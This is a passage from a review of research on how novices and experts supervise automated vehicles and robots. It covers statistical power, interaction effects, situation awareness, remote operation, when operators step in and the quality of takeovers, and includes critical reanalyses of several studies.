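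Takeover times from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. A high steering threshold can also bias the comparison within a single study. An expert who corrects early and gently may reach 10 degrees of steering later than a novice who jerks the wheel, or never reach it, and so appear slower.

A fast takeover can still be a bad one, so researchers also measure quality. Cao and colleagues found that the most common measures were how much the car wandered within its lane and the shortest time to collision, meaning how close in time the car came to hitting the obstacle. Other studies recorded hard braking or counted crashes. Quality measures are closer to what matters for safety, but they also depend on manual driving skill. An experienced driver may hold the lane better after a takeover without understanding any sooner why the car requested it.

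### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. Power depends on how many people take part and how large the difference is compared with the variation between individuals, which is usually measured by the standard deviation.

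The table gives the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80 per cent power, assuming one score per person.

| Experts and novices | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations | Share of novices that the average expert would then beat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 15 and 15 | 1.1 | 86% |
| 24 and 24 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.4 | 66% |

The last row gives the most realistic target. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) recommends planning for a difference of 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information, because that is about the average effect in psychology. A study of 5 experts and 11 novices would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference that size.

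Experts are usually scarcer than novices, and recruiting more novices soon helps little. With five experts, even a thousand novices would only reduce the smallest detectable difference from 1.6 to about 1.3.

When a very small study finds a significant difference, the estimate is probably too large. With 5 experts and 11 novices, the observed difference must be at least about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.4, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it roughly threefold. Journals tend to publish significant results, so published estimates are too large as well.

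A small study that finds no significant difference between novices and experts does not show that they are alike. Brysbaert calculates that a study would need 430 people in each group to show that a difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

### Do novices need a different display?

If a new display helps everyone, a company should give it to everyone. A separate display for novices makes sense only if the new one helps novices more than it helps experts, or if it helps novices and hinders experts. In both cases the display's effect depends on the user's experience, which statisticians call an interaction. The display's average effect across all users is called its main effect.

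An interaction is usually harder to detect than a main effect. Gelman (2023) sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose N people take part, half of them novices, and half of each group uses the new display. Scores vary between people with a standard deviation of σ. To estimate the display's main effect, the researcher compares two averages of N/2 people each, with a typical error of 2σ/√N. To estimate the interaction, the researcher subtracts the display's effect among experts from its effect among novices. This calculation uses four averages of N/4 people each, and the typical error doubles to 4σ/√N. Because the error is proportional to 1/√N, estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many people.

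So detecting an interaction takes four times the sample needed for a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times the sample. The table applies this to a display that shortens operators' response times by two seconds on average.

| Seconds saved by novices | Seconds saved by experts | Interaction, in seconds | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
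|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 16 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | The same |

If the main effect is 0.4 standard deviations, a study needs about 200 people to detect it, about 800 to detect an interaction of the same size, and over 3,000 to detect an interaction half that size.

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* (MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge) argues that interactions are not inherently harder to detect than main effects, because both are calculated by adding and subtracting the same four averages. This is correct, and it fits the last row of the table, where the display helps only novices and the two sample sizes are equal. Interactions are harder to detect when results follow the pattern people usually expect, in which a good display helps both groups but helps one somewhat more.

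A study with 80 per cent power for the main effect has only about 10 per cent power for an interaction half as large. Gelman calculates that if such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

Interactions also replicate poorly. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) cites an analysis of large replication projects in psychology and economics, in which 8 of 41 interactions were replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. Schweizer and Köppel think low statistical power is an important reason, along with researchers' habit of testing interactions they had little reason to expect.

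As an example of how these two problems combine, suppose researchers test 100 possible interactions and 25 are real. With 10 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance threshold, they would detect two or three of the real ones and get about four false alarms, so most of their significant results would be wrong. With 80 per cent power, they would detect 20 real interactions and still get about four false alarms.

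Researchers can study fewer people by having each person use both displays. They calculate how much each person gains from the new display, which removes the stable differences between people, and then compare the novices' gains with the experts'. Brysbaert finds that 100 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in one group and none in the other. With one display per person, detecting the same pattern could take about 800 people in all. Researchers should vary which display comes first, but novices will still have learned from the first display by the time they use the second.

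Some researchers claim an interaction without testing for one. They find that a display significantly helped novices but did not significantly help experts, and conclude that only novices need it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this as a very common mistake. Suppose the display saves two seconds in both groups, but the study has 40 novices and only 10 experts. The experts' average would be about twice as uncertain, so the same two seconds could easily be significant for novices and not for experts. To show an interaction, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

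### Counting people and counting responses

If 27 people each respond to four takeover requests, the study has 108 responses, but they are not all independent. Someone who is slow to respond to the first request will probably be slow to respond to the second, so the second response partly repeats the information in the first.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly each person's responses correlate with each other. For a correlation of 0.5, statisticians divide the number of responses by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The 108 responses are then worth about 43 independent ones for comparing people, such as novices with experts. They would be worth the full 108 if the correlation were 0, and only 27 if it were 1.

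A researcher who analyses the 108 responses as if they came from 108 people will be too sure of the results. In this example, if novices and experts don't really differ, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference anyway would be about 21 per cent instead of 5. To avoid this, the researcher can average each person's responses first or use a statistical model that accounts for who gave each response.

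Collecting more responses from the same people has a limited benefit. If each person's responses have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, even a thousand responses from each of the 27 people would give no more information than 54 independent responses. The correlation helps, however, when a study compares the same person's responses with two displays, because a generally slow person is slow with both and the slowness cancels out.

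### A checklist for reading a study

- Did the "experts" have domain, system or interface experience?
- How else did the groups differ? Look for age, gaming habits and familiarity with simulators, and for any attempt to match people or adjust for these.
- Did chance decide who used which display, or in which order?
- How many people were in the smaller group? This limits what the study can detect more than the total does.
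- Do the statistics treat several responses from one person as if they came from several people?
- If the researchers conclude that novices and experts need different displays, did they test the interaction itself?
- Did the study test what people knew about the situation, or did people rate their own awareness? If the experimenter hid the displays, would they also be unavailable in the real job?
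- For takeovers, what stopped the clock, and did the study also measure how safe the manoeuvre was?
- How many different situations did people face? A result from one staged failure may not apply to another.
- Did the researchers choose their main measure in advance? With ten unrelated measures and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent.
- If the study found no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?

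## What novices and experts notice, understand and predict

A supervisor spends most of the job watching, so their expertise has to lie mainly in what they notice and how they interpret it. Endsley notes in *Expertise and Situation Awareness* that people often think of expertise as physical skill, such as a top tennis player's. Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness (SA) explains why experience should also help with perceiving, understanding and predicting.

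### How experience helps at each level

Nobody can read every display at once. The operator's goal, such as getting a drone home, determines which information matters. Experts also use a mental model, their stored knowledge of how the drone works and what affects it, to decide where to look. If the drone slows down over the power line, the expert checks ground speed, motor power and battery together. A novice may read the displays in the order they appear, or watch the camera picture because it moves.

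A novice who finds the right readings still has to combine them in working memory, which holds only a few items for a few seconds. They must remember the planned speed, compare it with the actual speed, keep in mind that motor power is high, and think of a cause that fits. A new alarm can make them forget one of these items. An expert has seen this combination before and recognises it as a sign of a headwind, using a stored pattern that psychologists call a schema. Recognising the pattern takes little working memory, which leaves room to deal with the alarm.

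The expert predicts by running the mental model forward. Suppose a drone's battery is at 40 per cent, the last waypoint is 3 km ahead, and home is 3 km behind. The drone has 9 km left to fly, 3 km out and 6 km back. The plan was based on using 4 per cent of the battery per kilometre, but a headwind has raised this to 7. A novice who relies on the plan expects to use 36 per cent and sees no problem. A novice who applies the current rate to the whole trip expects to use 63 per cent and turns back at once. The expert knows that the wind will help on the way home and allows 3.5 per cent per kilometre for that part. The total is 42 per cent, so the drone would run out of power just short of home, but skipping the last waypoint is enough to prevent this.

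The same mechanism can mislead an expert. A damaged propeller, like a headwind, can slow a drone while its motors work hard. An expert who has seen a hundred headwinds and one damaged propeller may assume the cause is wind without checking for damage.

A supervisor also needs a mental model of the automation, which comes only from experience with the system or good training. In a 2025 study, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners, to think aloud while supervising what seemed to be a Level 3 car in real traffic jams. Two of the main themes in their comments were the need for continuous awareness of the situation and for a system whose behaviour they could understand and predict. The study had no novices, so it cannot show that experts care more about these needs, but it suggests that even highly skilled drivers have them.

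The three levels are not separate stages. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten British drivers watched eight videos filmed from a moving car. After each one, they described what was happening and then what would happen next. Some already made predictions while describing what was happening. One driver, describing a bend, immediately added that they would be slowing down because they could not see round it.

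### Where drivers look

If experts know where to look, their eye movements should differ from novices'. Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, reviewed 18 studies that compared 318 novices, who had driven for less than three years, with 320 experienced drivers. Experienced drivers scanned more widely from side to side, but the pooled results showed no reliable difference in how far the two groups scanned up and down, how many points they looked at, or how long they looked at each. The last result casts doubt on the common claim, which Linkov and Vanžura repeat, that novices look at things for longer at a time.

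Even the side-to-side difference is uncertain. The estimate comes from eight studies, and its plausible range is 0.29 to 2.05 standard deviations. Seven more studies measured side-to-side scanning but did not report the figures needed for pooling. Six of them found no significant difference, and the seventh compared experienced drivers with learners. Including all seven would probably have lowered the estimate.

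Novices may scan less because they are too busy steering or because they do not know where hazards tend to come from. If steering is the problem, automation removes it and a novice supervisor should scan as well as an expert, but automation will not help if novices lack knowledge of hazards.

Underwood and colleagues tested this in 2002 by showing drivers films of roads, with no car to control. The novices still scanned less. The researchers took this as evidence that novices have a poorer mental model, according to Mind Hacks' *Experienced drivers perceive the road differently* (2008). They also found that less experienced drivers notice less at the edges of their vision and are more likely to miss things that appear there suddenly.

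The film experiment had only 16 people in each group, and the wider evidence is less clear. When Robbins and Chapman pooled the studies that used films or still pictures on small screens, the difference in side-to-side scanning was not significant. It was significant in studies that used wide-screen simulators or real roads. But the two sets of studies did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not show that the difference disappears when nobody has to steer. The small-screen studies also gave drivers less to scan. The mental model explanation is therefore plausible, but it rests heavily on one direct test.

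### Where pilots, ship crews and controllers look

Brams et al. (2019) list three proposed features of expert gaze in general: more efficient search, more attention to what is relevant, and the ability to take in a wider area at each glance. Studies of professional operators give some support to the first two.

*Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 80 studies. In one, experienced pilots divided their time among many flight instruments without looking at any for long. In another, expert ship operators spent more time looking at the sea around them, while novices concentrated on the deck. In a third, which did not compare novices with experts, air traffic controllers who looked more often at the relevant parts of the screen detected more failures.

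Experts also differ in where they look. Martinez-Marquez and colleagues report that, regardless of experience, commercial pilots spend more time looking at the instrument panel and military pilots spend more time looking out of the window. Trainers therefore can't take a single expert scan pattern from the cockpit and teach it in a control room. A military pilot moving to a drone station would lose the view out of the window, so a commercial pilot might have less to relearn.

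### Anticipating hidden hazards

Kahana-Levy et al. (2019) report that experienced drivers anticipate hazards much sooner than young, inexperienced drivers when the visible cue relates only indirectly to the danger. For example, an experienced driver who sees a van parked by a crossing knows that a pedestrian could step out from behind it. Perception depends on prediction here, since the driver looks at the front of the van only because they expect someone to appear there.

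Researchers have used such hazards to measure how quickly drivers recover their awareness after a period of automation. In a simulator experiment, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), one group drove by hand throughout. In four other groups, drivers did another task for more than a minute while the car drove itself, and were told not to look at the road. They then had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a hidden hazard, depending on their group. Eye tracking showed that the manual drivers detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the 4-second group. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the manual drivers.

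These drivers were 18 to 22 years old. In *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) repeated the design with middle-aged drivers, the same four alert times and a manual control group. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall, and after an alert they reached a manual driver's level of awareness sooner than the younger group had.

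Experienced drivers' better overall anticipation could simply be an advantage they have in any car. Their faster recovery is more relevant to automation, because it suggests that they could manage with a shorter warning. A companion paper, *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016), raises the possibility of adjusting the alert time to the individual driver.

Age is the obvious confounder, since every driver in the more experienced group was also older. Older drivers may have been more cautious, or less absorbed in the other task. The team also compared its results with those of an earlier experiment, so the researchers may have recruited the groups differently. Experience is still a plausible part of the explanation. Robbins and Chapman note that reviews from the United States and Canada found that crash rates fall with driving experience at every age.

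The exact recovery times are less certain than the direction of the result. In a small experiment, a real shortfall at 6 seconds can easily go undetected, which would make 6 seconds look sufficient.

### Experience gained on a simulator

Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, tested 30 men aged 20 to 35 on a simulator in which they drove, watched their instruments and shot at targets. The "skilled" participants had used the simulator at least five times, while the beginners had only practised on training scenarios. The two groups therefore differed by a few sessions with one system and its interface, not by years in an armoured vehicle.

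The researchers used both SAGAT, which asks factual questions during a freeze, and SART, in which people rate their own awareness.

| Measure | Beginners | Skilled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT score | 71.5 | 79.25 | Not reported |
| SART score | 17.43 | 23.3 | Not reported |
| Correct operations | 92% | 97% | 0.125 |
| Shots on target | 83% | 95% | 0.305 |
| Time to destroy a target | 18.7 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 0.320 |

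The skilled group did better on every measure, but none of the differences that Pei and colleagues tested was statistically significant, and they report no test for either awareness score. Their results therefore do not support their conclusion that the skilled group's SA was "significantly" higher. The p-values match a comparison of only six scores in total, such as three per group, even though 30 people took part.

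The paper also reports a blink rate of about 60 per second for both groups, which is impossible and may be the eye tracker's frame rate. Its abstract says that awareness was lower with more automation, but the average SAGAT score was higher with high automation (83) than with low (73). The results are very weak evidence that a little practice with a system improves awareness of it.

### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

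Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubt that ideas of this kind explain anything. They call these ideas folk models and use complacency as their main example. They argue that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that nobody can prove a folk model wrong, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

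Applied to SA, the objection is that the reasoning can be circular. Suppose a remote assistant gives a car a wrong answer, and an investigator says the assistant had lost SA but has no evidence for this except the wrong answer. Similarly, "experts perform better because they have better SA" explains nothing if better SA just means performing better.

Endsley replies that awareness and performance are different things and that researchers can measure them separately. They score a pilot's SAGAT answers without regard to how the flight turned out. A study could therefore find that experts perform better than novices but know no more about the situation, which would count against the theory.

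The evidence supports Endsley on this point. If SA were just another name for performance, the correlation between them should be close to 1, apart from measurement error. Bakdash and colleagues found an average of 0.26. But a correlation that low also weakens the claim that awareness is a major cause of good performance, and it does not show which causes which, since someone who is coping well has more time to look around. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* also found that, of seven factors, the type of task had the strongest association with SA, so an expert's advantage in one task may not appear in another.

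Dekker and Hollnagel's objection remains strong when nobody measured awareness at the time, as in most accident investigations. Saying that the agent who answered "No" about the school bus lost situation awareness would add nothing to the fact that the answer was wrong. It would be more useful to find out what was on the agent's screen, for how long, and how the agent understood the question.

*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, takes a third position by arguing that systems, not people, lose SA. On this view, the awareness in the school bus case was spread across the car's cameras, the prompt and the agent, and the failure could lie in how information passed between them. Endsley rejects the idea that a display can be aware of anything. Whichever wording is better, the systems view is a useful warning for comparisons of novices and experts, because an expert with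 poor information may know less about the situation than a novice with good information.

### What remote operation removes

A remote operator usually gets less sensory information than a driver in the car. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe losses in vision, sound and the feeling of motion. When a driver moves, nearby objects shift across their view faster than distant ones, which helps them judge depth. A forward camera provides less of this information, and lower image quality reduces it further. Sound from the road may be faint or absent, and the operator has to hear any that remains over the noise of the control room. The operator also cannot feel the car move. Linkov and Vanžura suggest that researchers ask remote drivers specifically about speed and the road's slope, because a driver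 in the car feels both.

Endsley describes situation awareness as something a person builds up over the course of a mission, but a remote operator who wasn't watching the vehicle before a request arrives has to start from nothing. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions of the traffic afterwards, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' relative speeds.

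Remote operators gain SA much faster when the vehicle reports why it stopped. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles by Scholtz and colleagues, which Mutzenich and colleagues also describe, operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it could not specify the problem. These vehicles were crossing rough ground, so the times do not apply directly to an operator answering a robotaxi's yes-or-no question. Experience would matter most when the vehicle cannot specify the problem and operators have to find the cause themselves.

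Remote operators also gain some information, because a car's sensors can detect things a driver would miss and other cars in the fleet can report a closed road. But Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, concludes that remote operators will inevitably have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle. British guidelines, however, call for a remote operator to have the same situation awareness as a safety driver on board. Extra video does not necessarily close the gap, since people in one of Mutzenich's experiments did worse when they had a rear-view feed.

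### Why experienced drivers may lose more

Experience helps operators only if they can get the information they have learned to use. *Are experienced drivers more likely than novice drivers to benefit* (Alberti, Shahar and Crundall, 2014) reports a simulator experiment in which half the drivers had three screens, covering about 91 degrees, and half had only the central screen, covering about 42 degrees. The 20 experienced drivers had held a licence for an average of 10.5 years and the 20 novices for 1.6. The hazards in the analysis appeared on the central screen, so every driver could see them.

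With the wide view, experienced drivers looked further to the sides than novices did and approached hazards more slowly. With the narrow view, the experienced drivers drove more like novices, and the two groups' speeds did not differ significantly. The experienced drivers seem to have used the edges of the scene to prepare for hazards in the middle.

This is the best evidence here that a restricted view could reduce experienced drivers' advantage, but each combination of experience and screen width had only ten participants. The wide view reduced average crashes from 2.7 to 1.85 across both groups, and experienced drivers did not benefit significantly more. The participants were also driving, whereas a remote assistant looking at a stopped car has time to switch between cameras.

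Experience can also lead people to fill gaps in their picture of a scene with things that did not happen. In the study of ten drivers describing videos, one said they had signalled before passing a vehicle, although the video did not show this. The researchers attributed this to a schema, since drivers expect to signal when they pull out. Another driver reported a car flashing its lights when it had not, and a third described a second roundabout that wasn't there. The study did not test whether experts make more of these errors, but a remote operator with strong expectations and a poor picture of the scene could easily make them.

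### One remote scene, three operators

Suppose a robotaxi stops on a narrow residential hill behind a rubbish lorry that has its hazard lights flashing, and requests permission to cross the centre line and pass. The front camera shows the back of the lorry and part of the opposite lane, which is empty. The different kinds of experience could affect the supervisor's answer.

| | New recruit who seldom drives | Driver of twenty years, first day in the job | Equally experienced driver, after a year of assisting these cars |
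|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | The flashing lights and the empty lane | Bins on both pavements, and one worker | The same, and a second worker on the side camera |
| Understands | The lorry is blocking the road | The crew is collecting bins and will soon move on | The same, and that the car has classed the lorry as parked |
| Predicts | The car will pass safely | Someone may cross in front of the lorry, or a car may come over the hill | The same, and that the car may stop in the wrong lane if the lorry moves off |
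| Answers | Yes | Unsure | No, wait |

The recruit has seen everything in the middle of the picture and has no reason to look elsewhere. Only someone who knows how rubbish crews work would see any sign of danger in it.

The new operator with twenty years of driving knows that bins on both pavements mean people crossing the road. In their own car, they would open the window to hear whether the lorry was compacting rubbish or about to pull away, and edge out to see past it. They would also feel how steep the hill was, and so know how little warning they would have of a car coming over the top. At the desk they can do none of this. They may wait because they know what they are missing, or they may approve the request because passing a stopped lorry has nearly always been safe when the lane was empty.

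The third operator has the same knowledge of rubbish crews and has also learned which camera shows the far side of a lorry and what the car does when a gap closes. They still lack much of the lost information, but they know where to find a substitute for some of it.

During a SAGAT freeze at this moment, a tester could ask how many workers were in the road, why the lorry had stopped, and what the car would do if the lorry pulled away. The new operator would probably get the second question right and the third wrong. A total score would not show this difference, so a company testing recruits should look separately at answers about traffic and about the automation.

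## When novices and experts step in

The operators looking at the rubbish lorry only had to choose an answer, not when to give it, because the car had stopped and sent a request. Other supervisors must also decide when to act. Someone who sees a drone drift off course and sends it a new waypoint is making an intervention. Nothing prompts this decision, so the operator can step in too early, too late or not at all. In a takeover, the vehicle sends a request, and the main dangers are that the driver responds late or badly.

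A takeover can also be timely but unsafe, as when a driver grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into a van in the next lane. Experience could improve either the timing or the action.

### When to interrupt a machine that may recover

Suppose a robot has stopped beside a rock and may free itself. If the operator steps in when the robot would have recovered anyway, the interruption wastes 20 seconds. If the operator waits and the robot is stuck, the delay wastes 60 seconds. If the chance that the robot frees itself is p, stepping in wastes 20p seconds on average and waiting wastes 60(1 − p), so stepping in wastes less time whenever p is below 0.75.

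An expert who has seen the robot free itself nine times out of ten should therefore wait, while a newcomer who thinks the odds are even should step in. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but the expert has a better estimate of p.

Waiting to see whether the automation copes can be reasonable with a slow robot but could be reckless in a fast car on a motorway. If waiting too long does a thousand times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention, the driver should step in unless the automation has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of coping.

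### Supervising a robot in a tunnel

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, is the most direct comparison of when novices and experts intervene. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. Participants could see the 3D map the robot built as it moved, its planned route, camera images and status. They could intervene once per tunnel, by placing waypoints.

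The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. Each recording contained one deliberate failure. In three tunnels the robot got stuck, and in the fourth it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. The recordings also included earlier delays from which the robot recovered. The researchers measured each intervention against a baseline, the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds.

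Jiang and colleagues afterwards sorted the participants into three groups by their self-reported background. The 11 novices had little or no experience with AI, robotics or similar simulations. The 11 intermediates knew something about AI and robotics but were new to this simulator. The five experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years. Intermediates therefore differed from novices mostly in technical knowledge, while the experienced group also had practice with the system and its interface.

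Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who waited until closer to the failure point. When explaining their decisions, novices tended to mention visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. One intermediate reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solves a problem in that time. An experienced participant who had stepped in to save time thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself. Novices seem to have treated a stop as a failure, while the others seem to have thought it might pass. The intermediates were as new to the simulator as the novices, so general knowledge of robots may be enough to make someone wait.

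Most participants in every group placed waypoints near the robot's current position, but the direction the robot would face also mattered. Experienced participants consistently pointed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often chose a poor direction, which led to detours, and in the first tunnel they sent the robot into the narrow passage.

| Group | When they stepped in | Where they sent the robot | Ground covered, compared with the robot alone |
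|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (11) | Early | Often a poor direction | No significant difference |
| Intermediates (11) | Closer to the failure | Often a poor direction | More |
| Experienced (5) | Closer to the failure | Consistently away from trouble | More |

Some novices' interventions made the robot cover less ground than it would have alone. The difference between the intermediate and experienced groups was borderline.

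In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Its mistake there came near the end of the mission and was hard to see because the robot took a wrong turn instead of stopping. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. The rest must have used their one intervention on something else, often something the robot could have handled. Jiang and colleagues point to a similar pattern in real search-and-rescue trials by Robinson and colleagues (2022), in which even expert operators sometimes intervened unnecessarily.

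Allowing only one intervention probably made stepping in early look worse than it is. In a real mission, a novice who sent the robot the wrong way could see the result and try again. These participants never saw what their waypoints did, so they could not learn from them.

### How far to trust the CSIRO results

Jiang and colleagues treated the study's 108 responses as independent, although each of the 27 participants gave four. Their analysis therefore used 96 error degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation). A comparison between participants has only 24, which is the number of participants minus one for each of the three groups.

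The main finding, an effect of expertise on timing, has a reported F-value of 5.35. F compares the differences between groups with the variation expected by chance. With 24 degrees of freedom, it must exceed 3.40 to be significant. Correcting for repeated responses also reduces F to about 5.35 / (1 + 3r), where r is the correlation between one person's responses.

| Correlation between one person's responses | Corrected F | p-value |
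|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

The difference in timing is significant only if the correlation is below about 0.2. Someone's patience in one tunnel would then barely predict their patience in the next, which is hard to believe. The result for waypoint position is even weaker, because its F-value is 3.40 and any positive correlation would make it non-significant.

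The waypoint figures also contain at least one error. Jiang and colleagues report an F-value of 0.12 for the interaction between tunnel and expertise, but their printed sums of squares give about 4. An F-value of 4 would mean that the groups' waypoints differed more in some tunnels than in others.

The comparison between novices and the robot alone could also easily have missed a real benefit from the novices' help. The degrees of freedom imply only one unaided run per tunnel, so the test compared 44 novice runs with four robot runs. The paper also reports that intermediate and experienced participants beat both novices and the robot alone, with p-values below 0.001. A difference that strong between any two groups would push the overall F-value to about 5, but the reported value is 2.97.

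The pattern still makes sense and fits the reasons participants gave. But the study cannot show how large the differences are, because it had only five experienced participants, all from the small group of people who had used this simulator. A quick reanalysis that averages each person's four responses and tests the groups again would show whether the difference in timing remains.

### Confidence, and who should start the conversation

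Nineteen of the 27 participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates only 4.2. Jiang and colleagues report an F-value of 23.29 for this difference, but their means and standard deviations give about 9, which is still clearly significant (p ≈ 0.002). The intermediates' mean to two decimal places, 4.17, is possible with six whole-number ratings but not with seven.

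Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities, while intermediates know their limits. The novices' poor results give some support to the first claim. The second is doubtful, because the intermediates' interventions did help the robot, so they may have been underconfident. The researchers did not compare each person's confidence with that person's results, and the eight missing ratings all came from novices and intermediates. If the people who skipped the question were the least confident, the novices' average confidence rating is too high.

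The researchers also asked whether participants would help if the robot requested it. Twenty-five said yes and two had no preference. Most then said they would rather have the robot start the exchange than judge for themselves when to step in. The reported test result implies that 16 or 17 of the 27 chose this option, if the test assumed all three answers were equally likely.

Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as especially strong among novices and recommend that future interfaces prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. They found no significant effect of expertise on the preference, although with five experienced participants their test had little chance of detecting one. Nobody in the study had worked with a robot that requested help, so participants were guessing what they would like. A request can also help only with problems that the robot detects, and in the third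 tunnel the robot took the wrong turn without any sign of difficulty.

### When the car requests a takeover

The novices in the tunnel seemed to go wrong in deciding when to act. A takeover request removes that decision, so it should bring novices closer to experienced drivers if timing is their main weakness. Studies of Level 3 cars suggest that requests narrow the gap in speed of response but not in control of the car.

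*Are novice drivers competent to take over control* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulator, with time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they switched off the automation or took over, or in how close in time they came to a collision. But the novices' evasive manoeuvres were considerably less stable, mainly in speed control.

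The experienced drivers lost that advantage when a visual search task took their eyes off the road before the takeover. The task made them much less stable but had little effect on the novices. Chen and colleagues tested this interaction between experience and task directly, which makes the finding more credible.

*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that experienced drivers had better control. The study tested 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator, in traffic of either 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and made gentler sideways movements. These are differences in steering, whereas Chen and colleagues found that experience mattered mainly for speed control. The most likely reason is that the situations differed, since drivers rely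 on speed control when they have room to brake and on steering when they have to swerve.

Other research broadly agrees. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) report in *Highly automated driving* that earlier studies consistently found that experienced drivers took over better than inexperienced drivers but took about as long to do so.

Their own experiment used a much harder takeover. The 113 drivers in the analysis, aged 20 to 60, read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car drove at 110 km/h. The text stopped, and two seconds later the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and three seconds after the takeover request the nearer one entered the driver's blind spot. Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into the nearer car. Of the other 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and moved over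 behind both cars, and 22 moved in between them.

Schnebelen and colleagues then looked for the factors that best predicted success. Their final model included annual mileage but not age or years since passing the driving test, which is a good reason not to measure experience by how long someone has held a licence. Each additional 17,600 km a year raised the odds of success by about 24 per cent. For a driver with an average chance of avoiding a crash, this would raise that chance from 56 to about 61 per cent. Spatial working memory, tested by having people repeat a sequence of squares on a grid, had a larger effect.

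The model correctly predicted the outcome for 71 per cent of the drivers, compared with 56 per cent if it had predicted success for everyone. This modest improvement is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tested 32,767 combinations of measures and chose the one that worked best on the same drivers. Mileage on its own did not differ significantly between the drivers who crashed and those who did not. All the drivers had held a licence for at least two years, so the study provides little evidence about real beginners.

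| Study | Drivers | Speed of takeover | Quality of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 24 novice, 24 experienced | No significant difference | Experienced drivers steadier, unless their eyes had been off the road |
| Dai and colleagues | 26 novice, 25 experienced | Faster in dense traffic | Experienced drivers steadier in steering |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | 113, all licensed for two years or more | Not compared | Higher mileage slightly raised the chance of avoiding a crash |

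### Why experience may steady a takeover without speeding it up

A first movement of the wheel or pedal is partly a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations. A beginner can put their hands on the wheel as fast as anyone. Judging how hard to brake takes practice, and that judgment affects the quality of the takeover more than its speed.

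Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to respond. In one experiment in the review, the average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to 3.5 seconds when they had 11. Drivers therefore partly choose how quickly to take over. An experienced driver who could respond in two seconds may take another second to check the mirrors, and so appear no faster than a novice who acts without looking.

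A short takeover time is weak evidence of skill and can even be a bad sign. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a British simulator study of 97 people, who took over after activities such as watching a film or doing a puzzle. People using a phone often took over quickly because they kept using it as they began to drive. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after a request to take over. The study did not compare novices with experts.

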